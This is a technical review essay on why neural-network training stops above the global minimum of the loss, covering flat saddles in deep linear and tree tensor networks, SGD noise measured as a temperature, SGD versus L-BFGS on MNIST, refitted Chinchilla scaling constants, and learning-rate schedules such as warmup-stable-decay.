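With two layers and a start at w = 0.1, the weights reach 0.5 in less than 2 units of time. With ten layers they take about 12.5 million units, during which the loss falls only from 0.5 to 0.499. The loss then drops below 0.01 within about another 32 units. Anyone who stopped the run at 12 million units would see a flat loss curve and could easily conclude that training was stuck in a bad minimum.

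The delay comes from the saddle point where all the weights are zero. With ten layers, moving every weight by t from the saddle lowers the loss by about t¹⁰, while moving only nine of them leaves the loss unchanged. A small displacement from an ordinary saddle grows exponentially. At a degenerate saddle, where no direction has negative curvature, the loss may fall only as a power k > 2 of the displacement, and a run that starts at distance s₀ then needs time proportional to 1/s₀^(k−2) to escape.

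*Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with probability one, SGD on a deep linear network converges to the set of critical points, where the gradient is zero. The proof avoids the usual assumption that limits how fast the gradient can change, but it requires a penalty that grows at least as fast as the 2N-th power of the weights' overall size. The learning rates must also have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, and stay below certain limits. The problem is still open without the penalty, because nobody has shown that the weights stay bounded.

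Saddles are critical points too, so the theorem still holds if the ten-layer network starts with every weight at zero and stays there with a loss of 0.5. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and shrinking the learning rate makes a flat saddle take even longer to leave. A learning rate of 0.1/k^0.6 at step k shrinks slowly enough for the theorem, but covering 12.5 million units of time would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ steps. In experiments, Nguegnang and colleagues found that the weights also stayed bounded when the learning rate shrank more slowly than the theorem allows, so its conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

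### Tree tensor networks

A deep linear network can only represent linear functions, so it cannot represent parity. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study a generalisation that can, the tree tensor network. Each node combines the vectors it receives from its children and passes the result to its parent. The combination is linear in each vector separately, as the product xy is linear in x and in y. A tree with no branches is a deep linear network. An edge's bond dimension is the number of entries in the vector passed along it.

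We can represent the bit 0 by the vector (1, 0) and the bit 1 by (0, 1). A node for exclusive or, which outputs 1 when its two input bits differ, is then a 2 × 2 × 2 array of zeros and ones. A balanced tree of n − 1 such nodes computes the parity of all n bits. For n = 32, it has 31 nodes and 248 weights. With other weights, a node can ignore one or both of its inputs, so the same tree can represent the parity of any subset of the bits, and Kearns's theorem applies to it.

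The main theorem of Furman and colleagues is that, for squared error and any target the tree can represent, every local minimum with minimum norm is a global minimum with zero loss. A point has minimum norm if no other weights that compute the same function have a smaller sum of squares. For two weights with product 1, the pair (1, 1) has minimum norm and (10, 0.1) does not. Furman and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

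The restriction to minimum-norm points is less severe than it looks, because continuous-time training that starts at such a point stays among them, and weight decay pulls other runs towards them exponentially fast. Bad local minima can exist elsewhere, and Furman and colleagues construct one in a tree with three leaves. Even from such a minimum, some path leads to lower loss without the loss ever rising, though the path may first have to cross a long flat stretch.

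The proof shows how to escape from any critical point with positive loss. At such a point, the vectors on at least one edge do not use all the dimensions available to them. If the point has minimum norm, the nodes at both ends of the edge have zero weights in the unused direction. Changing one of these nodes alone therefore has no effect, because its neighbour ignores the change. Now take a whole group of N nodes connected by such edges and change them all by an amount t in the unused directions. The output changes by t^N U, where U is a pattern we can choose to reduce the error. The loss changes by

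−at^N + bt^(2N)

for some positive a and b, which is negative when t is small. The point is therefore never a local minimum, but if N is large the loss falls extremely slowly at first.

These results depend on their assumptions. Furman and colleagues cite known examples of bad minima when the tree cannot represent the target, when the loss is not squared error, or when the network contains a loop. The tree also uses each input only once, unlike a standard neural network. ReLU networks can have bad local minima even when they can represent the target.

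### A flat saddle halfway to parity

For parity, Furman and colleagues examine the point where every weight in the tree is ½. The network then gives each of the two answers a score of ½ on every input. The correct scores are 1 and 0, so the loss is 0.125.

Let u₊ = (1, 1) and u₋ = (1, −1). At this point, every node is half the product of three copies of u₊. The error in the output is −½ times the product of n + 1 copies of u₋, one for each input bit and one for the answer. To reduce this error, the output must gain a component along that product. Since u₊ and u₋ are perpendicular, an unchanged leaf or root contributes a factor of zero to that component, so all n/2 leaves and the root must change together.

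Near this saddle, the loss can therefore fall by at most a constant times s^(n/2+1), where s is the distance from the saddle. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the true power is n − 1, which would mean that every node has to change, and their numerical checks at n = 4 and n = 8 agree with this. For n = 32, the power is at least 17. If the loss fell by exactly s¹⁷, a run starting at distance 0.1 would need about 4 × 10¹² units of time to escape. With the conjectured power of 31, it would need about 10²⁶.

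A proof that a model has no bad local minima therefore doesn't limit how long training takes, or how high the loss is when the training budget runs out. After a billion steps, this tree could still have almost all of its excess loss of 0.125, even though it can represent the target and a downhill path exists.

It is less certain that such saddles make parity hard. Furman and colleagues prove that this saddle exists, but not that ordinary runs pass close to it, and it would hardly delay a run that starts at distance 1. Gradient noise could also help a run escape, because there is no barrier to cross. Furman and colleagues present degenerate saddles as a possible cause and leave the effect of noise to future work.

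Most practical targets are probably much easier than parity because a network can make progress on one part at a time. The majority value of 31 bits, for example, has a correlation of 0.14 with each bit, which the gradient would reflect from the start. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw the benefit of learning in parts when they trained a network on sets of images, each showing a sloping line, to predict the parity of the number of lines that sloped downwards. With only this parity label, training slowed as the sets grew, and once the sets were large enough, 20,000 steps brought no visible progress. Training was much faster when the loss also included a label for each image, and those runs lasted only 2,500 steps.

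## Image classifiers: measured temperature and deeper minima that SGD misses

Parity is an unusually hard target, and SGD trains image classifiers much more easily. Their remaining gap to the global minimum more likely comes from gradient noise and unfinished descent. Sadrtdinov and colleagues studied the noise by measuring a temperature in trained networks instead of calculating it from assumptions about the noise.

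### Temperature as a trade between loss and entropy

Their hypothesis is that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises the free energy

F = U − TS,

where U is the average training loss after training has levelled off and S is the entropy of the weights, −E[log p(θ)]. Entropy is higher when the weights are more spread out. At T = 0, minimising F means minimising the loss, while at higher temperatures a wider spread can make up for a higher loss. Chaudhari and Soatto also described SGD as minimising a free energy, but with the potential Φ in place of the loss and a temperature fixed in advance by η/B. Sadrtdinov and colleagues keep the actual loss and work out the temperature from the results.

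To find the temperature at some learning rate, they compare runs at many learning rates and look for the value of T that makes F lowest at the chosen one. At that lowest point, a small change in the learning rate changes U and TS by the same amount, so

T = dU/dS.

In a quadratic valley with d directions and noise of variance σ² in each, U is dησ²/4 above the bottom. The width of the distribution grows as √η in every direction, so S is (d/2) log η plus a constant. Dividing the change in U by the change in S gives the usual answer, ησ²/2.

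Since they choose T to minimize F, the hypothesis can fail only if no such T exists or if T does not rise with the learning rate. This is a fairly weak test, because higher learning rates tend to raise both the loss and the entropy, which makes dU/dS almost certain to be positive. The only further requirement is that each extra unit of entropy raises the loss by more than the last.

Some non-Gibbs distributions would also pass this test. For example, if the noise in a two-dimensional valley has variance 1 in one direction and 3 in the other, dU/dS equals η, although the temperatures in the two directions are η/2 and 3η/2. A measured temperature can therefore be an average over directions with different temperatures, so it does not show that SGD would favour the deepest valley as the temperature falls.

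### Networks with weights of fixed length

Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained two sizes of convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The one with 8 channels was too small to fit all the training images, while the one with 64 was large enough. Each run used a batch size of 128 and lasted 1.6 million steps, or about 4,100 passes through the data.

They also kept the weight vector at length 1 by moving it back onto a sphere after every step. They did this because many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant doesn't change the output, so only the direction of the weights matters. But if the weights double in length, the gradient halves, and a step of a given length turns the weights only half as far. The effective learning rate therefore falls to a quarter, even though η is unchanged.

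The gradient of a scale-invariant network is perpendicular to its weights, so in ordinary training each step makes the weight vector slightly longer and lowers the effective learning rate, unless weight decay shortens the vector again. The noise floor can therefore fall during a run even when η is constant, which obscures the relation between learning rate and loss. Fixing the vector's length prevents this, but it also means that the measured temperatures do not apply directly to networks whose weights can grow.

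### Estimating entropy from nearest neighbours

An accurate entropy estimate would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of weights. Sadrtdinov and colleagues used a rough estimate instead. They took N = 1,000 points from a stretch of a training run, joined each point to its 50 nearest neighbours, and added up the lengths of the connections to get a total length ℓ. The estimate, up to a constant, is

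S = d log ℓ − (d − 1) log N,

where d is the number of weights. If every distance doubles, S rises by d log 2, as the true entropy would. The unknown constant does not matter, because the temperature depends only on differences in entropy.

The estimate is less accurate when the distribution changes shape. Suppose the weights are equally spread in all directions, and then the spread doubles in half of the directions and halves in the rest. The true entropy is unchanged, but the typical distance between points rises by a factor of about 1.46, which adds roughly 0.38d to the estimate.

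The estimate also depends on the length of the window. A direction of curvature h takes around 1/(ηh) steps to settle, so at η = 0.001, 1,000 steps are enough only for directions with curvature of about 1 or more. In flatter directions, the distance covered within the window grows in proportion to η, whereas the width of the settled distribution grows as √η. If every direction were this flat, the estimated change in entropy would be twice the true change, and the estimated temperature would be half the true temperature. The estimated temperature would still rise with the learning rate, so the trend is more reliable than any particular value.

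### What happened at different learning rates

In the 8-channel network, both loss and entropy levelled off, except at the smallest learning rates, where the runs had not finished. Final loss and entropy were higher at higher learning rates. At the highest rates, the network did little better than guess, and both quantities approached their values for weights drawn uniformly from the sphere. Sadrtdinov and colleagues excluded the unfinished runs and the runs at these highest rates, and found that temperature rose smoothly with the learning rate in the rest.

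These results are good evidence that noise contributes to the gap in a network too small to fit its data. L* is above zero for this network, but its value is unknown, so the experiment does not show how far the lowest plateau is from it.

The 64-channel network behaved similarly at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01. Its temperature was much lower at a given learning rate, but that does not necessarily mean a smaller gap. In a quadratic valley the excess loss is dT/2, where d is the number of weights and T is the temperature, and widening a network from 8 to 64 channels gives most convolutional layers 64 times as many weights.

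At lower learning rates, the loss and entropy of the larger network kept falling, so there was no stationary distribution to measure. Sadrtdinov and colleagues instead divided the rate of change of the loss by the rate of change of the entropy. This ratio fell steadily towards zero. They interpret this as the temperature dropping suddenly to zero below some learning rate, where SGD minimises the loss itself.

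Gradient descent without noise would also produce a falling ratio, so the fall does not show that noise played any part. Let r be the distance from the bottom of a quadratic valley of curvature h. The loss above the bottom is hr²/2, and the entropy estimate falls as d log r while r shrinks at a steady rate. The ratio is then hr²/d, or twice the excess loss divided by d. This "temperature" therefore falls whenever a run approaches the minimum.

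### Signal and noise near the minimum

A better explanation is the signal-to-noise ratio, the length of the full gradient divided by the typical size of the gradient noise. In the first section's model with targets 1 and −1, the full gradient at x is x and the noise has size 1, so the ratio is |x|. The ratio falls to zero at the minimum, and noise dominates the steps long before SGD gets there. At η = 0.1 the typical distance from the minimum is 0.23, so the ratio levels off near 0.23. In the model whose two examples share a minimum, with curvatures 0.5 and 1.5, the noise has size |x|/2. The ratio is then 2 at every distance from the minimum, so the full gradient never becomes small compared with the noise.

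Sadrtdinov and colleagues illustrate the difference with points on an ordinary sphere. Each training example is a great circle, and a point's loss on that example is its squared distance from the circle's plane. Two great circles always cross, so two examples share a point of zero loss, and SGD with one example per step converged to it. A third circle usually doesn't pass through the crossing points, so no point has zero loss on all three examples. With the planes x = 0, y = 0 and z = x, for instance, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.098. With three circles, SGD kept fluctuating around the minimum, and it stayed further away at higher learning rates.

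The measurements on the small image network are consistent with this account. The full gradient and the typical minibatch gradient both levelled off, and the signal-to-noise ratio settled at a higher value when the learning rate was higher. In the larger network both gradients shrank, as expected, but the minibatch gradient shrank more slowly, roughly as the full gradient to the power 0.78. When the full gradient had fallen by a factor of 100, the minibatch gradient had fallen by a factor of only about 36.

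An exponent below 1 means the network was not truly overparameterised, as Sadrtdinov and colleagues define the term. The minibatch gradients might eventually stop shrinking, or they might start to shrink as fast as the full gradient, and finding out which would take an impractically long run. Training on smaller subsets of the images brought the exponent closer to 1.

If the power of 0.78 held all the way to the minimum, SGD would still have a noise floor. In one dimension, each step's gradient reduces x² by about 2ηhx², while the noise adds an amount proportional to η²x^1.56. Closer to the minimum, the noise term shrinks more slowly than the gradient term, and the two balance at an excess loss proportional to η^4.5. Halving the learning rate would lower this floor about 23-fold, so at small learning rates it could easily be too low to detect. The experiment supports the claim that a larger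 network trains much closer to its minimum, but it cannot show that the gap goes to exactly zero.

The fixed weight length may be part of the reason. With cross-entropy, an ordinary network can keep reducing the loss by making its outputs larger, but a normalised network with weights of length 1 can only make them so large. Its lowest possible loss is therefore slightly above zero, and the loss on different images may be lowest at slightly different weights. The results also cover only plain SGD at one batch size, without momentum or Adam.

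### A second optimiser finds lower loss

Lowering the learning rate removes noise but leaves SGD slow along flat directions. Suppose a valley has curvature 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Gradient descent is stable only for learning rates below 0.02, and at 0.01 it takes about 6,900 steps to halve the distance to the minimum along the flat direction. Newton's method divides the gradient in each direction by its curvature and reaches the bottom in one step.

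Neural networks do have valleys like this. *Precision Machine Learning* trains a student network with 40 neurons per layer to match a teacher of the same depth with three per layer, so L* is zero. After 30,000 steps of the Adam optimiser, the student's loss surface had a few directions of high curvature and many that were almost flat. The gradient pointed mostly along the steep directions, but the way to lower loss was mostly along the flat ones. The paper compares this shape to a canyon and reports that standard optimisers can leave a significant optimisation error.

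L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method, estimates curvature from changes in the gradient over its most recent steps. The estimate requires accurate gradients, so the method normally uses every training example at every step. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, computing one such gradient takes as much computation as about 470 gradients on batches of 128.

A comparison of SGD and L-BFGS trained four small networks on MNIST: a fully connected network, a convolutional LeNet, an LSTM (a network that reads its input in sequence) and an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. Each method trained each network from 75 random starts, and the comparison kept the best 48. When L-BFGS ran long enough to fit the training data closely, it reached minima with much lower training loss than SGD did.

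L-BFGS reached a lower loss than SGD, a successful challenge in Yeganegi's terms, so SGD's loss exceeded the global minimum by at least the difference between the two. Discarding the worst L-BFGS runs does not weaken this argument.

The difference is only a lower bound on the gap, because L-BFGS could have stopped at poor minima too. But if a classifier gets every training image right and its last layer can grow without limit, L* is zero and the remaining loss is the whole gap. The gap can't be found this way for an autoencoder that has to compress its input, since even the best one will usually make some errors.

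The size of the gap may not be the same in larger networks. More weights make it easier for SGD to fit the data, which could shrink the gap, but a large model may also have more flat directions left to descend when training stops.

### Barriers or unfinished descent

The MNIST comparison does not establish that a barrier kept SGD out of the deeper solutions, although calling them "minima" suggests one. The L-BFGS solutions had longer weight vectors than the SGD ones, and once a classifier gets its training images right, longer weights alone can lower the loss. In a two-class problem, doubling the network's output from 5 to 10 in favour of the correct class cuts the cross-entropy from 0.0067 to 0.000045, and the loss never rises in between. Some of the deeper minima might therefore lie further down the same valley that SGD was descending.

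The comparison also included a search for low-loss paths between 300 random pairs of solutions from each set of 48. Paths between two L-BFGS solutions climbed higher than paths between two SGD solutions in every network except the autoencoder. Such a search can overestimate a barrier by missing a lower route. More importantly, each path joined two solutions from the same optimiser, so the search did not measure the barriers between SGD solutions and deeper L-BFGS ones. Fitting the training data more closely raised the barriers between L-BFGS solutions in only two of the four networks.

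*Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected* (2025) argues that minima are not isolated. For LeNet5, ResNet-18 and a small image transformer, it reports low-loss paths between every pair of independently trained copies it tested. This is good evidence that barriers between typical solutions are low, but a limited number of pairs cannot prove that the whole low-loss region is connected.

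Both sets of results can be right, because whether two minima are connected depends on what loss counts as low. Two minima with a loss of 0.0001 and a barrier at 0.005 are connected if "low" means below 0.01, but not if it means below 0.001. A barrier of that size would hardly matter to someone who wanted a working classifier, but it could still stop SGD from getting all the way to the global minimum.

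A more decisive experiment would start at the SGD solutions and follow the full gradient in small steps for a very long time. If the loss fell to the level that L-BFGS reached, it would mean SGD had stopped too early, whereas if the loss levelled off above that, it would mean SGD had been in a worse valley.

### When a deeper minimum gives a worse network

The deeper L-BFGS solutions did worse on test images than the SGD solutions. Stopping L-BFGS when the test loss was lowest gave adequate results, with average test losses of 0.097 for the fully connected network and 0.042 for LeNet. The autoencoder, however, did not overfit strongly even when trained with L-BFGS for longer.

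In a linear model, label noise can make the population loss rise as the weights move to the training minimum. Suppose the model is trained on 1,000 examples with label noise of variance 1, and the true weight is 0.1 in a direction of curvature 0.01. The noise shifts the training minimum away from the true weight by a random amount with variance 0.1, ten times the square of the true weight. On average, moving the weight from zero to the training minimum lowers the training loss by 0.00055 but raises the population loss by 0.00045. With 100 such directions, the training loss falls by 0.055 and the population loss rises by 0.045.

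Along the flatter direction, the best place to stop is about 9 per cent of the way to the training minimum. Gradient descent at η = 0.1 gets there in roughly 100 steps, by which time it has nearly reached the minimum along any direction of curvature 1. An optimiser that corrects for curvature moves at the same rate along both directions, so it fits the noise much sooner. This could explain why SGD did better on test images despite its higher training loss. Another possible explanation is that the L-BFGS solutions seemed to lie in sharper valleys.

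Quasi-Newton methods can generalise well. In 2011, a convolutional network trained with L-BFGS had an error rate of 0.69 per cent on MNIST, then a record for methods that didn't distort the images or pretrain the network.

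## Language models: loss above the floor when training stops

Overfitting is a much smaller problem in language-model pretraining than in the MNIST comparison, but unfinished descent is a much bigger one. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its training set is so large that training usually uses each passage only once, so the loss on each new batch is a fair estimate of the population loss. The model also has too few weights to memorise the whole set, and training stops when the computing budget runs out, usually while the loss is still falling.

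Even a perfect model would have a positive loss, because text is not fully predictable. If two words are equally likely to come next, the lowest possible cross-entropy at that point is log 2, or about 0.69.

### Three levels of loss

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the final losses with the formula

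L = E + A/N^α + B/D^b,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are fitted constants (B is not the batch size here). E is the irreducible loss, which the formula approaches when both N and D grow without limit. E + A/N^α is the loss that a model of size N would reach with unlimited data, and L is the loss that the run did reach.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their published constants imply an excess loss of about 0.08 from limited size and 0.16 from limited data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 usable data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. Their fit cuts the data term by more than half.

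| Constants | E | Excess from size | Excess from data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| The same, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 accounts for part of the difference. The rest arose because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made their optimiser stop before it reached the best constants.

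The corrected constants are still uncertain. The standard error of E is 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's total excess under the new fit. The fitting problem is not convex, so the standard procedure runs a local optimiser from a grid of starting points (4,500 for this formula) and keeps the best result (*Ambiguous Fits*, 2026). *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in another of the 2022 methods, which fits parabolas to runs that used equal compute. E also depends on the text and how the model splits it into tokens, so Chinchilla's value does not carry over to newer models.

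If the formula holds for unlimited data, more training would bring the population loss of a model of Chinchilla's size down to E + A/N^α, so L* can be no higher than that. The run's gap is then at least the data term, which is 0.075 under the corrected fit. The gap could be larger, because the formula describes only the losses that trained models reach. If every run of a given size ended in a valley 0.1 above the lowest one, E + A/N^α would include that 0.1.

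The part of the gap that the formula shows shrinks slowly as the amount of training text grows. Lowering the data term from 0.075 to 0.01 would take about 250 times as much text, or 350 trillion tokens.

### A river at the bottom of a valley

Gradient noise also adds to the gap. It persists at the minimum because even a model that gave every next token its correct probability would get a non-zero gradient from almost every token. Practitioners therefore lower the learning rate before they stop training. In the warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls quickly at the end. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase and sharply during the decay.

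*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the drop in loss when the learning rate falls by comparing the loss surface to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. The run moves down the river while noise pushes it from side to side. A high learning rate moves the run downriver faster but also keeps it higher on the valley's sides, so some of its progress doesn't show in the loss until the learning rate falls.

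Suppose that following the river lowers the loss by 0.0002 per unit of time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η, and that noise across the valley adds η to the average loss. Starting from the river, 10,000 steps at η = 0.1 lower the loss by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and 10,000 steps at η = 0.01 lower it by 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. A run that spends 9,000 steps at η = 0.1 and then steadily reduces η to 0.01 over the last 1,000 lowers the loss by about 0.18. Those last 1,000 steps lower it by 0.10, five times as much as the 1,000 steps before them.

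Wen and colleagues prove that SGD behaves in this way if the river is straight, the valley changes shape slowly, and the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in all directions across the valley and absent along it. Progress along the river then depends on the sum of all the learning rates, while the loss from noise depends on the latest one. (They give this noise term as (d − 1)ησ²/2, but their update rule leads to half of that, in agreement with the quadratic noise floor.)

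The quadratic model also gives the best way to lower the learning rate. Let v be the variance of the weights in a direction of curvature h. The learning rate that reduces v most in a single step is hv/(h²v + σ²), and each such step raises 1/v by h²/σ². Starting from the noise floor, the learning rate should therefore fall at once to about half and then follow

ηₜ = η/(2 + hηt).

With hη = 0.1, cutting the noise term tenfold takes 180 steps, but in a direction 100 times flatter it takes 18,000. Even the slower case is far faster than the cooling that annealing theory requires, because the run only has to settle within one valley, without crossing barriers.

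To test the river-valley picture, Wen and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between checkpoints of a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights. Between two checkpoints taken 5 billion tokens apart while the learning rate was constant, the loss fell and then rose, like a cross-section of a valley. When the learning rate decayed between the two checkpoints, the loss fell smoothly all the way. These results fit the picture, but they do not show that there is a river, because noise around any bowl-shaped minimum could also put two checkpoints on opposite sides of it.

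Wen and colleagues suggest that unpredictable text creates the steep sides of the loss valley. In a simple model that learns a separate next-word distribution for each context, the curvatures for one context add up to 1 − Σpⱼ², where pⱼ are the true probabilities. The sum is 0.5 for two equally likely words, but only 0.02 if one of them has a probability of 0.99. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented sentences that named residents of different cities. Lowering the learning rate helped more for cities whose residents' names were less predictable (correlation 0.39). For cities with the most predictable names, the loss ended slightly higher than with a constant learning rate.

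### How large the drop is

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, measured the drop in another GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 10,000 steps with a constant learning rate of 0.0006 after warmup, and used the last 1,000 steps to lower the rate to various final values η. Except at the smallest values, the final loss was close to

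3.145 + 110η.

Keeping the learning rate at 0.0006 therefore leaves the loss about 0.066, or 2 per cent of the loss, above the value found by extending the line to a learning rate of zero. No run reached that value. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and was higher at smaller final rates, because the learning rate fell too quickly for the noise to die down.

*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a similar benefit for models that learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. Lowering the learning rate improved their loss by a steady 2.45 per cent, or about 0.07 at a loss of 3.

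For a model and data set the size of Liu and colleagues', the corrected Chinchilla formula attributes about 0.74 of excess loss to limited model size and 0.59 to limited data. The comparison is rough because Hoffmann and colleagues used different text, but it suggests that noise adds about a tenth as much loss as limited data does, even before the learning rate falls. If a run then lowers its learning rate to a tenth of the peak, a common choice, and the noise has time to settle, noise adds about 0.007. Most of the gap that the formula can measure is therefore distance the run still has to travel along the river.

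### Is the learning rate a temperature?

The temperature model predicts that the loss rises linearly with η. Liu and colleagues build a set of "thermodynamic laws" on this, with the learning rate as the temperature.

They trained with Adam, which divides each gradient by its typical size, and they approximate it by sign descent, which moves every weight up or down by exactly η. Stronger noise then makes the sign wrong more often, so the average pull towards the minimum is proportional to hx/σ, while each step still adds η² to x². The two effects balance at an excess loss of

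√(π/32) ησ

per direction, which is proportional to σ and not to σ².

This formula matches the measured slope of 110 only if there are about 5 million steep directions, or 4 per cent of the number of weights. Liu and colleagues calculated that number from the slope and did not count the directions independently, so it does not confirm the theory. The straight line does not require a Gibbs distribution either, because unequal noise in a quadratic valley also produces a straight line.

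Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested whether a larger batch has the same effect as a lower learning rate. Their main experiments used models with 93 and 170 million weights. After 10 billion tokens, they divided the learning rate by 16, multiplied the batch size by 16, or divided the learning rate by 4 and multiplied the batch size by 4. All three changes produced nearly identical loss curves, while dividing only the learning rate by 4 produced a clearly different one.

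These results are good evidence that the ratio of learning rate to batch size controls late training. They also count against the sign-descent formula. A batch 16 times larger reduces σ only fourfold, so the formula predicts that it leaves four times as much noise as dividing η by 16. But with the figures from Liu and colleagues, that difference would be only about 0.012, which could be hard to see on a loss curve. The stochastic differential equation for SGD depends only on this ratio even when no Gibbs distribution exists, so the matching curves also do not establish a temperature in the full sense.

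Zhou and colleagues use the two-basin formula to argue that larger batches lead to deeper basins, but another of their results is easier to explain with a single river valley. They quadrupled the batch size at different times in several runs, and the losses, plotted against the number of steps, ended up on the same curve. They say their theory cannot fully explain this. In the valley picture, runs with the same learning rate travel equally far along the river in the same number of steps, and the noise depends only on the current batch size. If the noise had sent the runs to different basins, the timing of the increase should have had a lasting effect.

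A true temperature would also help a run cross barriers. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that no training setting, including the learning rate, meets the conditions for an equilibrium temperature. Raising the learning rate did not, on net, help runs cross barriers, and the strength of SGD's noise changed by a factor of 2.5 between stages of learning. These results are compatible with the valley picture, in which the run has no barrier to cross.

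Noise may also slow the run if the valley narrows downstream, because it pushes the weights back towards lower curvature, as the oscillations at the edge of stability do. In the model of Liu and colleagues, this push has the same effect as adding the noise term times the logarithm of the curvature to the loss. With a noise term of 0.066, a 10 per cent increase in curvature in every steep direction acts like a rise in the loss of 0.066 × log 1.1, or about 0.006. If the river falls by less than this over the same stretch, the run stops advancing.

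Liu and colleagues looked for this effect by training at constant learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, then bringing all runs to 0.0006. For the same sum of learning rates, the final losses were nearly equal, though slightly lower after a smaller constant rate. The push therefore seems weak early in training, but they note that it could strengthen in longer runs.

### Predicting the loss under a new schedule

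The loss depends on the order of the learning rates, as well as on their sum and the latest value, because flatter directions take longer to settle. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) accounts for this with a formula that combines several power laws. With constants fitted on at most three runs, the formula accurately predicts loss curves for other schedules. It also follows from a quadratic loss if curvature and noise vary across directions according to certain power laws, so its success is not evidence that all directions have the same temperature.

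*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) adds a simpler correction to a scaling law for models that process images and text. Each cut in the learning rate lowers the loss gradually, with half of the reduction occurring within about 170 steps.

### A convex bound with the right shape

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found that a bound for convex losses has much the same shape as real loss curves. Let M be the sum of the learning rates over T steps, and ωₖ the share of that sum used at step k. Let R be the distance from the starting weights to some comparison point x*, and G a bound on the typical length of the gradients. For SGD on a convex loss, the expected final loss exceeds the loss at x* by at most

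R²/(2M) + (G²M/2) × C, where C = ω_T + Σ ωₖ²/(ωₖ₊₁ + … + ω_T)

and the sum runs from k = 1 to T − 1. The first term shrinks as the run travels further. The second penalises large steps, especially near the end, when few steps remain to correct them. With the best choice of M, the bound is RG√C.

For R = G = 1 and 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.033 with a constant learning rate, 0.022 with a WSD schedule that decays over the last fifth of the run, and 0.020 with linear decay throughout. During the WSD run, the bound falls from 0.050 to 0.039 between steps 4,000 and 8,000, then to 0.022 over the last 2,000 steps, a sudden drop that also occurs in real runs.

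Schaipp and colleagues used the bound to predict how much to raise the peak learning rate when switching a 124-million-weight model from WSD to linear decay. The predicted factor of about two agreed closely with their experiments, and the final loss fell from 2.966 to 2.9535. In a related set of runs, they estimated that lowering the loss by 0.01 at a constant learning rate would take about 6 per cent more steps.

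A sudden drop can occur without gradient noise. Schaipp and colleagues saw one in gradient descent on a convex problem with two parameters, where the loss surface has sharp creases. Near a crease, the gradient stays large on both sides, so steps of a fixed size keep overshooting. The drop in the bound is also clear only if the gradients do not shrink towards zero during training.

### Why the loss is still not convex

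The proof of the bound uses the convexity inequality only between the points the run visits and x*. A loss can satisfy that inequality along one path and still have many separate minima elsewhere. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why the convex theory fits so well. Their bound is also for SGD, while most of the evidence comes from Adam.

Symmetry shows that the losses of real networks are not convex. Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the loss unchanged. If the loss were convex, averaging the weights over all possible orders could not raise it. But this average makes every neuron in the layer identical, which would greatly raise the loss of almost any trained network.

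Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026), in *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules*, point out that a loss that depends only on the direction of the weights, as normalisation layers can ensure, is convex only if it is constant. To see why, take any weights u and v and a large number κ. The point (1 − 1/κ)u + v lies on the line between u and κv, and κv has the same loss as v. Convexity then requires

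L((1 − 1/κ)u + v) ≤ (1 − 1/κ)L(u) + L(v)/κ.

As κ grows, this becomes L(u + v) ≤ L(u). Since u + v can be any point, the loss must be the same everywhere.

The evidence on how fast the loss falls is mixed. For a convex loss with a minimum at a finite distance, the bound with a well-tuned decaying schedule shrinks as 1/√T. The data term in the corrected Chinchilla fit shrinks more slowly, as D^(−0.37), so over long enough runs it would exceed any bound of that form. However, *ScheduleFree+* (2026) finds that, after an early phase, the loss of a 2-billion-weight model trained with averaging instead of learning-rate decay closely follows 1/√T. The same paper calls it "unreasonable" to expect the convex bound to apply to such a network.

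The bound can also rank schedules wrongly, as it did when Graldi and colleagues compared WSD with the cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout the run, on models with 124 and 720 million weights. The weights grew during training, so the same learning rate changed their direction less and less, and WSD's effective learning rate was already falling during its constant phase. A new bound, based on how far the weights' direction changes, gave the right order. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) similarly predicts loss curves from a learning rate adjusted for the size of the weights.

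The new bound still assumes a form of convexity, but only within a limited region of the sphere of possible directions, and it compares the final loss with the minimum in that region. Schaipp and colleagues similarly allow x* to be the nearest local minimum. Neither bound limits how far the minimum it uses lies above L*.
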